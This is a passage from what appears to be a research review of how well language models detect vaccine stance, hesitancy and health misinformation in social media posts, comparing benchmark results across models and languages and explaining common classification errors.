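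Some of the more detailed labels were much harder to assign than others. For posts that contained misinformation, the best model identified the topic with a weighted F1 of 0.96, but the level of risk with only 0.40. The experts themselves hardly agreed about risk (kappa 0.30), so no model could have scored well on it.

### Errors that occur even in English

Annan and colleagues illustrate the typical mistakes with posts they wrote themselves, to protect the privacy of real users. Five of these posts are summarised here with each model's answer. The third targets herd immunity, the protection that unvaccinated people get when most others are immune.

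| Constructed post | Reference label | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the measles vaccine but calls the COVID-19 vaccine ineffective | Positive (about MMR) | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Is alarmed that measles is back and that parents are refusing vaccines | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Negative | Positive |
| Tells vaccine refusers, sarcastically, that herd immunity will handle it and dead children are the cost of freedom: "Moo!" | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative | Positive |
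| Mocks people who shout about freedom but would sooner try bizarre "natural remedies" than a proven vaccine | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Negative | Neutral |
| Complains that the HPV vaccine doesn't cover all strains and the clinic is too far away, so may wait | Hesitant (confidence and convenience) | Not hesitant | Not hesitant | Hesitant (complacency) | Hesitant (confidence) |

In the first four posts, the writer sounds angry or worried and supports vaccination, at least against measles. The weaker models seem to have reacted to the tone and to phrases such as "dead kids". None of the four models got the fourth post right, because the writer implies support for vaccines only through whom they mock.

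The labels are part of the problem with the first post. It supports one vaccine and rejects another, so no single label for "vaccines" is correct. An agency that cares about measles should name the measles vaccine in the prompt, or ask about each vaccine separately.

The last post shows why indirect hesitancy matters. GPT-4 correctly labelled it as hesitant but missed the person's distance from the clinic as a reason. An agency that saw only "lack of confidence" might respond with information about the vaccine's effectiveness, but this person also needs a closer clinic or an evening appointment.

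These examples don't show how often errors occur, but *Beyond Accuracy* gives some counts. Both models returned a summary of their reasoning for 1,981 tweets. They were both wrong on 295 of these tweets, and gave the same wrong label on 262. In 159 of these shared errors, the models assigned a side to a neutral tweet. The researchers also found that the models took sarcasm literally and mistook criticism of government policy for opposition to the vaccine. Sometimes the final label contradicted the model's stated reasoning.

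Llama 3.3 misread the anger in one post from Gyawali and colleagues, labelling it as against vaccines. The writer was complaining about not being able to get a vaccine because the age of eligibility kept going up, and ended with "KNOCK IT OFF". Another of their examples is less clearly an error. The annotators marked a factual sentence about the search for an HIV vaccine as favourable, while the model labelled it as having no stance, which seems at least as reasonable.

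Neutral posts are the most common difficulty in these tests. Llama 3.3 recognised only 23% of them, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 71%. Even a recall of 71% can produce many errors, because neutral posts can be the large majority. If 740 of 1,000 posts are neutral, as in the Swiss sample, a model with that recall wrongly assigns a stance to about 215 of them, nearly as many as the 260 posts that really have one.

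Models also miss false claims in personal stories. Wojtczak and colleagues describe a post that promoted raw vegetable juice as a cure for serious illness. The human panel tended to see it as misinformation, while the models treated it as someone's experience or opinion. Many vaccine posts are also personal stories, so this error could matter to agencies, but the example comes from 2023 and 2024 models.

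### What newer models have improved

The clearest improvement was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On the same posts from Annan and colleagues, F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.85 for hesitancy and from 0.63 to 0.90 for neutral posts. GPT-4 also interpreted the "Moo!" post correctly, unlike GPT-3.5.

Newer models also know more about vaccines. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (2026) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions, and they averaged 86% in English. Across all the languages tested, the odds of a correct answer were 1.57 times as high for newer flagship models as for earlier ones. If an earlier model had an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, a newer flagship model would have about an 86% chance. Better knowledge should help a model recognise a false claim, but it doesn't help much in telling whether the writer is joking.

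Accuracy on the cancer posts shows no sign of improvement since 2024. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5 had a weighted F1 of 0.885, while GPT-4o, which is almost two years older, scored 0.888. GPT-5.5 found less of the misinformation (91%, compared with 97%) but raised fewer false alarms.

This is weak evidence that progress has stopped, because the test was unlikely to detect any. The reported kappa of 0.78 implies that the joint verdict of the four screening models matched the experts on about 89% of the posts. The best individual models were also right on 88% or 89%. Most good models probably give the same answers to these relatively clear posts, including the same wrong answers, which would make their scores similar. A fairer test would include the posts on which models disagree.

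More reasoning has not reliably helped either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, o4-mini's accuracy was 0.819 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.810 at the highest, apparently because it interpreted plain facts as implied support. In the vaccine knowledge test, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the odds of a correct answer by about a fifth. Wojtczak and colleagues found an improvement with such a prompt, but it amounted to four posts out of 61.

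The 2025 reasoning models still made errors on sarcasm, neutral posts and criticism of policy. The newest models may handle these much better, but the cancer test did not measure these errors separately.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The accuracies in the table do not by themselves show that GPT-4 is better than o4-mini. They need to be compared with the last column, which gives the accuracy of a classifier that always chooses the most common label.

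| Test | Posts | Task | Best result | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annan and colleagues | 7,515 from X, Reddit and YouTube | Sentiment towards vaccines, three classes | GPT-4: F1 of 0.90 to 0.93 per class | 38% |
| Annan and colleagues | The same | Hesitant or not | GPT-4: F1 of 0.85 for "hesitant" | 61% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 3,060 from X | Stance, three classes | o4-mini: macro-F1 of 0.82 | 37% |
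| Gyawali and colleagues | 500 from X | Stance, three classes | Llama 3.3: macro-F1 of 0.62 | 38% |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 390 from Reddit, on cancer | Misinformation or not | GPT-5.5: weighted F1 of 0.90 | 60% |
| Wojtczak and colleagues | 61 from X, on many subjects | Misinformation or not | GPT-4 Turbo: F1 of 0.81 for "misinformation" | 72% |

The scores use different measures. An F1 of 0.81 for "misinformation" is lower than the 0.84 a classifier would have scored by flagging all of those 61 posts. The difficulty of the posts also differs, because some researchers dropped posts on which people or models disagreed. Only a comparison on the same posts, with the same reference labels, can show that one model is better than another.

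The share of posts in each class can change a score even when the model's error rates stay the same. In the hesitancy test, 39% of the posts were hesitant. GPT-4 found 86% of these and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others, which gives the F1 of 0.85. If an agency used GPT-4 on a stream where only 10% of posts were hesitant, and the error rates were the same, it would correctly flag about 86 posts out of 1,000 and wrongly flag about 86 more. Half of its flags would be false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.63.

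## How much does accuracy change from one language to another?

Accuracy seems to fall modestly outside English for a strong recent model and severely for a weaker one. The best evidence comes from *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the same health claims in English and ten African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged 88% of the claims correctly in English and 83% on average in the African languages. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, dropped from 80% to 61%.

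Those were carefully written claims about health in general. No published test seems to have measured how well a model finds misinformation in the same vaccine posts across several languages. Most multilingual scores come from different posts in each language, and often from different tasks, so like the English scores, they cannot be ranked. For example, GPT-5.1's score on Brazilian WhatsApp messages cannot be compared with o4-mini's score on English tweets.

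### Why a multilingual average can mislead

The widest set of results is for PH-LLM. *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this family of models, built to monitor health discussions on social media. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with LoRA in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The training set contained 593,100 instructions, each paired with its correct answer. It drew on 30 social media datasets that people had labelled for 96 tasks, including vaccine attitudes, hate speech and misinformation, and on six question-and-answer datasets. The researchers used ChatGPT to translate their instructions, so that the training set had instructions in 29 languages. Each post stayed in its original language and was paired with an instruction in a randomly chosen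 language.

They then tested the models, without examples in the prompt, on 39 tasks from ten datasets that they had kept out of training. Nineteen tasks used English posts and 20 used posts in Arabic, Indonesian or Chinese. The 32-billion-parameter PH-LLM averaged 57.9% on the English tasks, compared with 50.7% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the other 20 tasks it averaged 61.4%, and GPT-4o 59.1%. (Most of these scores are F1 expressed as a percentage.)

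Both models have higher average scores outside English, but they almost certainly aren't better there, because the two averages cover different tasks. One English task is to find tweets voicing suspicion that politicians are using vaccines to push their own agenda. Only 125 of 1,977 tweets did so, and PH-LLM scored 28.8% on the task. One Chinese task is to identify whether a post on the social network Weibo comes from a personal account, and PH-LLM scored 89.4% on it.

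Averaging the published task scores separately for each language gives a different picture:

| Language of the posts | Tasks | PH-LLM 32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19 | 57.9% | 50.7% |
| Arabic | 11 | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Chinese | 8 | 70.1% | 59.5% |

PH-LLM scored below GPT-4o in Arabic and Indonesian, and its overall lead came entirely from Chinese. Most of that lead came from one task, finding Weibo posts that express willingness to be vaccinated. PH-LLM scored 83.3% on it and GPT-4o 43.1%, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.3 points between their multilingual averages. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored only 8.2%, while answering "yes" to every post would have scored 72.5%. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 seem to have applied a narrower definition of "willingness" than the people who labelled the posts. Weak Chinese probably had little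 to do with GPT-4o's low score, since Qwen 2.5 comes from a Chinese company and scored even lower.

The tasks closest to misinformation detection vary just as much. The third column below shows what a classifier would score by flagging every post.

| Task | Language | Flag everything | GPT-4o | PH-LLM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an unsupported fact about COVID-19 or its prevention | English | 15.7% | 24.1% | 24.2% |
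| Endorses a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | English | 28.1% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| Contains misinformation about COVID-19 | Arabic | 25.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| Contains fake information (yes, no or maybe) | Arabic | unclear | 22.9% | 41.8% |
| Mentions rumours or other negative news about vaccines | Chinese | 15.9% | 41.7% | 66.7% |

PH-LLM's scores on the two English tasks differ by 53 points, more than the difference between any two languages in the table, even though both tasks use the same set of tweets. The tasks also differ in what they count. The Chinese task counts negative incidents involving vaccines, which may have actually happened, so a model could do well on it without recognising any false claims. These scores therefore don't show whether PH-LLM is better at detecting misinformation in Chinese than in Arabic.

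### Earlier tests in Arabic and in three middle-income countries

The Arabic misinformation tweets in that table come from a 2021 dataset whose title, *Eating garlic prevents COVID-19 infection*, quotes one of the rumours. Earlier open models did poorly on these tweets. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, scored 23.8%, slightly worse than flagging every tweet, and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 scored 28.5%. Size also made a big difference. After the same training, the smallest PH-LLM scored 17.6% and the largest scored 57.7%.

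Kim, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation in Middle Income Countries*, labelled 5,952 tweets from Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, posted between 2020 and 2022. They further trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual variant of BERT, on the nearly 19 million tweets they had collected, then fine-tuned it. Examples of misinformation were scarce, so they used GPT-3 to generate more. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on misinformation. GPT-3 scored 0.57 when prompted to classify tweets without examples and about 0.76 with five.

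| Country | Tweets in English | Macro-F1, relevance to vaccines | Macro-F1, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 99% | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Brazil | 77% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Indonesia | 46% | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The researchers attribute the differences between countries to the share of tweets in English, since the model was trained mostly on English. This explanation fits Nigeria's lead but not the misinformation scores for the other two countries, because Brazil had far more English tweets than Indonesia but scored lower. The rumours and their wording also differ from country to country, so a comparison like this cannot isolate the effect of language, which would require testing the same content in each language.

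### Tests with the same content in every language

In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested the same claims in 21 languages. They took 1,975 nutrition and health claims that EU or UK regulators have authorised for food and translated them with GPT-4o-mini. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and several small open-weight ones, then judged whether the evidence supported each claim. Each model judged each claim three times, and the majority answer counted.

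Average accuracy was about 0.98 in Portuguese, 0.97 in English, 0.92 in Korean and 0.89 in Persian. The error rate in Persian, about 11%, was therefore more than three times the English rate of about 3%. Accuracy generally fell as a language's grammar and word order became less like those of English, though for most of the models the decline was gradual.

However, all of these claims were true, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100% in all 21 languages. The test therefore measures specificity (how often models accept true claims) but not recall (how often they detect false ones). The lower score in Persian could reflect a general tendency to reject claims, which would help a model catch false ones.

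Specificity still matters to an agency, because it determines how many accurate posts are wrongly flagged. If the same error rates applied to 1,000 posts of which 900 were accurate, the models would wrongly flag about 29 posts in English and 101 in Persian. But the rates would probably differ, because authorised food claims are unusually easy to classify. Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 true and false English health claims from a fact-checking dataset. The best models were wrong on about 28% and the worst on 44%. About 63% of the true-or-false claims in the original dataset are true, so answering "true" every time would have been wrong on about 37%.

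The quality of the translations is also uncertain. Garg and Fetzer had GPT-4o-mini translate the claims back into English and used embeddings to compare the results with the originals. The average similarity was high, at 0.91, but this check can miss a single changed word, as it can with near-duplicate posts.

In *Multilingual Symptom Detection on Social Media*, Jannah, Aco and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models, large and small, on text that looks more like social media. Crowdworkers had written 640 short posts in which the writer might or might not have symptoms such as a fever or a cough. English and Japanese versions already existed, and human translators from a translation service produced five more. The models labelled the posts for eight symptoms. Average F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.73 in German, 0.72 in French, 0.71 in Japanese, 0.69 in Arabic and Indonesian, and 0.66 in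 Filipino.

The gap of 0.09 between English and Filipino is about the same as the gap between the three larger models (0.74) and the three smaller ones (0.66). An agency that chooses a small model to save money may lose about as much accuracy as it would by moving from English to Filipino. However, finding symptoms is an easier task to define than finding misinformation, and it requires less knowledge of the world.

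AfrIFact comes closer to misinformation because it includes false claims. Annotators wrote claims in English about 93 documents from the World Health Organization's website, and native speakers translated the claims and documents into ten languages. A model received a claim and the document, and had to decide whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or didn't contain enough information. The three answers were about equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the results without examples in the prompt, along with the amount of text in each African language in a large web collection:

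| Language | Web text (MB) | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | not given | 88.3% | 79.5% |
| Swahili | 2,400 | 84.8% | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 630 | 83.0% | 67.8% |
| Amharic | 509 | 87.0% | 71.7% |
| Shona | 266 | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| Zulu | 257 | 80.7% | 64.9% |
| Igbo | 251 | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Yoruba | 239 | 82.1% | 45.2% |
| Oromo | 88 | 82.5% | 59.7% |
| Twi | 25 | 79.2% | 44.2% |
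| Wolof | 5 | 77.4% | 44.6% |

With roughly 700 test claims per language, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but the larger differences are clear. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell 11 points from English to Wolof, while Gemma's fell 35, to not far above guessing. Choosing a better model would help speakers of Wolof, Twi and Yoruba much more than speakers of English.

A model can score low in an African language for reasons other than the language. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model specialised in African languages, averaged 33% in those languages without examples in the prompt, which is what guessing would give, and it also scored 33% in English. With three examples, it rose to 69% in the African languages and 79% in English, so it apparently couldn't follow the task in any language without them. Someone who tested it only in Hausa might have blamed the low score on the language.

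AfrIFact also gives the model the right document, whereas an agency would have to find it first. Software for picking out the relevant sentences was much worse in the African languages than in English, so the accuracy gap between languages would probably be larger in a complete fact-checking system.

### Topic transfers better than stance

The loss also depends on the label. Nasuto, Iacus and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models identify immigration attitudes in online discourse regardless of language*, studied tweets about immigration in 13 languages, but their labels (unrelated to immigration, neutral, supportive or opposed) resemble those for vaccine posts. They fine-tuned four versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model: one on English tweets, one on Spanish, one on both, and one on twelve languages. None was fine-tuned on Korean.

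The English-Spanish version was the best at recognising unrelated tweets, even in languages not used in its fine-tuning. The twelve-language version was better at classifying stance. Its advantage was large for tweets that supported immigration, but small and statistically uncertain for those that opposed it. The researchers suggest that people express stance through features that differ between languages, such as idioms, slogans and the use of capital letters.

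The explanation is plausible, though the twelve-language version also had more training data, which could account for some of its advantage. The reference labels were also not very reliable. Annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), and for Arabic, Hungarian, Indonesian and Korean, one of the two worked from machine translations.

Similarly, in the tweets from Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, scores for relevance to vaccines were within about one point of each other, while those for misinformation differed by nine points. An agency can probably trust a relevance filter in a new language sooner than stance or misinformation labels.

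Nasuto and colleagues also report that as few as 75 labelled tweets in a language, perhaps a day's work for one annotator, were associated with visible gains in accuracy. They did not vary the number of tweets in a controlled way, so this example is encouraging but 75 shouldn't serve as a target.

### Why accuracy drops

Researchers have proposed several causes for the differences in accuracy between languages, but the available tests do not separate them well. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, list the main ones from earlier work: too little training text, poor coverage of a language and its culture, models that are too small, and the way models split text into tokens.

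Low-resource languages, which have little text for training models and few labelled datasets, are at the greatest disadvantage. Meta has reported that only 8% of the training text for its Llama 3 models was in languages other than English. In the immigration study, accuracy tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of the training text, although the researchers had to use the shares for Llama 2 as a stand-in. In AfrIFact, the two languages with the least web text, Wolof and Twi, also have the lowest scores.

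The amount of web text in a language cannot fully explain these differences. Yoruba has nearly as much web text as Igbo, but Gemma scored 18 points lower on Yoruba. Oromo has about a third as much text as Yoruba, yet Gemma scored 14 points higher on Oromo. Italian is common online, but it was the third hardest language in the immigration study, after Polish and Hungarian.

A model can also get a fact right in one language and wrong in another. Datta and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It answered correctly in English and German, but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Similarly, a model might recognise a false claim about a vaccine in English and miss it in Bengali.

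A model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is less efficient for some languages than for others. It has a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a large collection of text. Common English words end up as one token each, while words in a language that was rare in the collection are split into several.

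Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, while a character in the Amharic script takes three. The Amharic word for vaccination, "ክትባት", has four characters, so it takes 12 bytes. A byte-based tokeniser that had learned no Amharic would turn it into 12 tokens, none meaningful by itself. The model would have to reassemble the word before it could interpret the post. Processing the post would also cost more, because companies charge by the token.

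This mechanism is real, but its effect on these scores is uncertain. Among the African languages, GPT-5.2 scored highest on Amharic and Gemma scored second highest on it, despite its non-Latin script. The three languages on which Gemma did worst all use the Latin alphabet. Modern tokenisers probably cover Amharic fairly well. None of the multilingual tests above compared different tokenisers in the same model.

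People often write on social media in a dialect that differs from the standard language of books and news. In one of the Arabic datasets used to test PH-LLM, 898 of the 1,703 tweets were labelled as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and the other 805 as a North African or Middle Eastern dialect. The symptom posts, which translators wrote in Modern Standard Arabic, leave out the dialects used in almost half of those tweets. Translated tests therefore probably underestimate how hard real posts are to classify.

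Some claims make sense only to people with local knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that Indonesian tweets about vaccine ingredients often claimed that they were not halal, meaning permitted under Islamic law. In Brazil and Nigeria, tweets on the same theme were more often about microchips. If a model's training text on vaccine rumours is mainly American, it will include many examples of the microchip claim, but it may not include enough about halal certification in Indonesia for the model to classify the halal claim correctly.

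Local events can also change what ordinary words refer to. The researchers' search terms included "shot", and in October 2020 most of the Nigerian tweets containing "shots" were about protests against police violence. Only 22% of the tweets they collected from Nigeria were about vaccines, even though nearly all of the labelled Nigerian tweets were in English. A test that translates English posts into other languages cannot detect this problem, because the translations contain only the rumours in the original posts, not local ones.

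### Does translating posts into English help?

If models are best in English, the obvious remedy is to translate the posts first. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small open-weight models from 2024 on 190 fact-checked claims per language. Each model received a claim and a fact-checking article, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English, so the models could judge the same claims in the original language and in English.

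| Model | Language | Original claims | Translated into English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% | +32.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% | +39.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% | +4.2 points |

For comparison, Llama scored 80.0% on claims originally in English, and Qwen 58.4%. Translation closed only part of the gap.

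These scores have the opposite weakness to those of Garg and Fetzer. Almost all the Romanian and Greek claims were false, and only the verdict "refuted" counted as correct, so a model that answered "refuted" every time would have scored 100%. The percentages also match a total of 190 claims per language, including the few that fact-checkers had not rated false, so they seem to be the share of claims that the model labelled "refuted". Translation made Llama reject more of these claims. The test had no true claims, so it is unknown whether translation also made Llama better at telling false claims from true ones.

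In the immigration study, translation lowered accuracy. Nasuto and colleagues had a model translate tweets into English and compared the results with labels for the original text. Even when the translation was rated good, the odds of a correct label were about 32% lower. For a tweet with a 70% chance of a correct label in the original language, this would mean about a 61% chance after translation. Their example is the Italian word "clandestini", a pejorative term for migrants who are in the country illegally. A translator may turn it into "undocumented migrants", which loses much of the hostility.

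At least three differences could explain why the results conflict:

- **The task.** A factual claim can survive a clumsy translation, since "the vaccine contains a microchip" is false however someone phrases it. Stance often depends on tone and word choice, which translators tend to smooth out.
- **The translator.** GPT-4o-mini is a capable commercial model. The immigration study used a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, which is much weaker, because better translation would have been too expensive at the scale the researchers had in mind. They estimate that translating 10 billion tweets with GPT-5.4 would cost about $2.9 million, a thousand times as much as classifying them with their own model.
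- **The classifier.** Llama 3.1 8B did very badly in Romanian, so it had a lot to gain. The immigration classifiers had been fine-tuned for their task, one of them on tweets in twelve languages, and had less to gain.

Some direct evidence supports the last explanation. In the fact-checking study, both models were tested on the same claims with the same translator, but Llama, which was much worse than Qwen in Romanian and Greek, gained far more from translation.

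A rough rule follows from this. Let O be a model's accuracy on the original posts, E its accuracy on equivalent posts written in English, and L the accuracy lost through translation errors. Translation helps if

E − L > O

For Llama in Greek, E was 80.0% and accuracy after translation was 64.2%, so L was about 16 points. In German, Llama scored 70.5% on the original claims. If L were also 16 points for German, translation would have lowered the score to about 64%. This is only an illustration, because the claims differed between languages and translation may well be better from German than from Greek.

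AfrIFact allows a cleaner calculation, since its claims and documents are the same in every language. A perfect translation into English would return the English original, so the English score is the most that translation could achieve. Translation could therefore raise GPT-5.2's score in Swahili by at most 3.5 points, a gain that a few translation errors could easily cancel out. Gemma could gain up to 35 points in Wolof, but translation is also likely to be worst for languages like Wolof, for much the same reasons that classification is.

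Translating names and slang is particularly risky. When Datta and colleagues tried several translation systems, some turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A translator could do the same to a vaccine's brand name or local nickname, and the classifier could not recover the original. An agency that translates posts should keep each original next to its translation so that a reviewer can check both.

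### The language of the prompt

An agency also has to choose a language for the instructions, whether or not it translates the posts. The tests of PH-LLM used English instructions for Arabic and Indonesian posts, and Chinese instructions for Weibo posts. Jannah and colleagues used English instructions for all seven languages, and they cite earlier studies in which commercial models did better with English prompts than with translated ones. Garg and Fetzer wrote their instructions in the language of the claim, so some of the drop they found in Persian could come from the instructions rather than the claims.

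None of these researchers reported results for both English and local-language instructions on the same posts, so the size of the effect is unclear. English is a reasonable starting point, given the earlier studies. But local experts can read and correct instructions in the local language, which can also include rumours in the words people use.

The language of the instructions can also affect the format of the answer. Datta and colleagues found that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, and had to tell them explicitly which language to use. A program written to read the Portuguese labels "SIM" and "NÃO" would fail to read a "yes". Specifying the exact labels in the prompt, as codes or English words, avoids most of these failures. It also makes it easy to test the English and local versions of the instructions on the same few hundred labelled posts and keep the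 better one.

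## Which posts are mislabelled, and how do the errors differ between communities?

The most detailed record of errors outside English comes from Brazil, where dos Santos and colleagues compared 20 classifiers on the same 950 WhatsApp messages about vaccines. Two of the best had nearly the same score, but GPT-5.1 found almost all the misinformation and raised many false alarms, while a simple trained classifier missed more misinformation and raised fewer false alarms. Researchers attribute errors to dialect, religion, traditional medicine and other local features, but they have measured only some of these effects, and mostly on topics other than vaccines.

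### The Brazilian WhatsApp messages

WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so researchers can read only the groups they join. The Brazilian dataset, WhaVax, draws on an earlier project that registered several accounts and joined large public groups through invitation links. It found these links on sharing sites and through web searches that started from political keywords. After filtering by keyword and removing near-duplicates, dos Santos and colleagues had 80,257 messages about vaccination from 14,322 users in 932 groups, sent from 2020 onwards. They drew 950 at random for labelling.

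Because the search began with politics, the dataset probably contains too many politically active groups and too few family groups. Errors on political messages may therefore be more common in this dataset than in, for example, a group of parents from one school.

Four medical professionals practised on smaller batches and refined their guidelines, then labelled every message. A message counted as misinformation if at least three of them agreed.

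| Experts who chose "misinformation" | Messages | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 204 | Misinformation |
| 3 | 82 | Misinformation |
| 2 | 84 | Not misinformation |
| 1 | 138 | Not misinformation |
| 0 | 442 | Not misinformation |

The classifiers' scores varied widely. All the prompted models in this table received the same eight examples.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on embeddings from Qwen 8B | 0.791 |
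| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.734 |
| BERTimbau (a Portuguese BERT), fine-tuned | 0.712 |
| A classifier that flags nothing | 0.411 |
| Qwen 30B, prompted | 0.383 |

The prompted Qwen model did worse than a classifier that flags nothing would have. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on too little Portuguese or had trouble following instructions. Trouble following instructions seems more likely, since the best score in the table came from a method that used embeddings from a smaller Qwen model.

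The top three scores are too close to separate statistically. But the published recall and precision imply very different numbers of errors for GPT-5.1 and logistic regression:

| | GPT-5.1 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.707 |
| Precision | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| Misinformation messages found, of 286 | 267 | 202 |
| Misinformation messages missed | 19 | 84 |
| Other messages wrongly flagged, of 664 | 173 | 82 |

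Nine in ten of GPT-5.1's errors were false alarms, while logistic regression's errors were evenly split between false alarms and missed misinformation. Switching from logistic regression to GPT-5.1 would find 65 more misinformation messages but raise 91 more false alarms. The switch is worthwhile if people check every flagged message, but not if the flags are charted unchecked.

The training probably explains much of the difference. Logistic regression learned from about 760 messages at a time, all labelled by the same four experts, so it could learn what they counted as misinformation. GPT-5.1 had eight examples and no definition of misinformation, and seems to have applied the term more broadly than the experts did.

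The tied messages may also make GPT-5.1 look worse than it is. Half the experts considered each of these 84 messages misinformation, but the reference labels count them as "not misinformation", so flagging one counted as a false alarm. Dos Santos and colleagues do not report how many of them GPT-5.1 flagged. If it flagged all 84, they account for almost half of its false alarms, and leaving them out would raise its precision from 0.61 to 0.75. It would still have flagged about 89 messages that at least three experts did not consider misinformation.

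### The messages that most classifiers got wrong

Dos Santos and colleagues published five messages that at least 16 of the 20 classifiers mislabelled. The first three are paraphrased here, and the last two are translations.

| Message | Experts' label | Classifiers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In capitals: hundreds of thousands are dead because a politician refused to buy vaccines, and he is a genocidal murderer | Not misinformation | 18 |
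| Brussels is rioting against "genocidal vaccines" and health passports, and everyone should join in and break everything | Not misinformation | 17 |
| Please spend an hour on this shocking report, in which a leading vaccine scientist talks about vaccination | Not misinformation | 17 |
| "China admits that the effectiveness of its Covid-19 vaccines is not high" | Misinformation | 16 |
| "Who knows if it was some vaccine that went wrong?" | Misinformation | 16 |

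The writer of the message in capitals wants more vaccination and is furious that a politician didn't buy the vaccines. The researchers think classifiers have learned to associate inflammatory language with false content. The association holds in this dataset, where misinformation messages contained an average of 36 capital letters, compared with 13 in the others, and about four times as many emojis. A classifier that relies on style will often be right, but it will mislabel angry messages that make no false claim about vaccines.

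The Brussels message is harder to judge. "Genocidal vaccines" falsely implies that vaccines kill people on an enormous scale. The experts apparently treated the phrase as rhetoric, but one could easily defend the 17 classifiers that flagged it.

The message about the scientist makes no claim about vaccines. Any false claims would be in the video, which the classifiers did not receive. If the video was misleading, a flag would have been useful to an agency even though it counted as an error in the test.

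The China message reads like an ordinary headline, and the head of China's disease control agency had made a similar remark in April 2021. The experts presumably considered it misleading because it leaves out context such as how well the vaccines prevented severe illness. This omission would have mattered in Brazil, which used a Chinese vaccine from the start of its vaccination campaign. A classifier can't recognise the problem from the wording alone and needs this background.

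The meaning of the question about a vaccine that "went wrong" depends on an earlier message, because "it" could refer to a death, an illness or something else. The prompt could have included the previous message, but this test presented each message alone.

Longer messages are sometimes harder to classify than short ones. *VaxGuard* (2025) tested models on vaccine misinformation written by other language models and found that detection got worse as the texts got longer. Short messages may be hard because they lack context, while a false claim in a long message may be hard to pick out among accurate statements.

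### The same classifier in different groups

The share of labelled messages that were misinformation varied greatly between the WhatsApp groups. It was more than 60% in some and close to 100% in a few. The same error rates would therefore give a different share of false alarms in each group, as with the hesitancy labels in English.

If GPT-5.1 kept its recall of 0.935 and wrongly flagged 26% of messages without misinformation in every group, then out of 100 messages in a group with 60% misinformation, it would flag about 56 correctly and about 10 wrongly. In a group with 5% misinformation, it would flag about 5 correctly and about 25 wrongly.

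Error rates probably also vary between groups. The table below lists features of posts that could cause this. A "false alarm" is a post that a classifier wrongly flags as misinformation, and a "miss" is misinformation that it overlooks.

| Source of error | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coded words and spellings | Misses | Measured, on artificial English posts |
| Dialect and non-standard language | Both | Measured, on other subjects |
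| Mixed languages | Both | Partly measured, on sarcasm |
| Religious language | False alarms | Measured, on comments about women |
| Traditional remedies | Both | Argued |
| Local politics | False alarms | Measured, on a few messages |
| Distrust based on real abuses | Both | Argued |
| Images, videos and voice notes | Misses | Use of images measured, missed posts not counted |

### Coded words, dialects and mixed languages

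People sometimes disguise words so that a platform's software won't detect their posts. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tested seven models on disguised English claims about COVID-19. The models generally still caught familiar respellings but missed more of the claims that used code words. The claims were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often real posts escape detection this way.

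Some odd spellings express an opinion rather than disguise a word. The Brazilian word "vachina" combines "vacina" (vaccine) with "China", and 670 people used it in 274 of the WhatsApp groups. It is mainly an insult to Chinese vaccines, so it is better evidence of the writer's stance than of a false claim. A classifier that treated the word as proof of misinformation would wrongly flag some messages.

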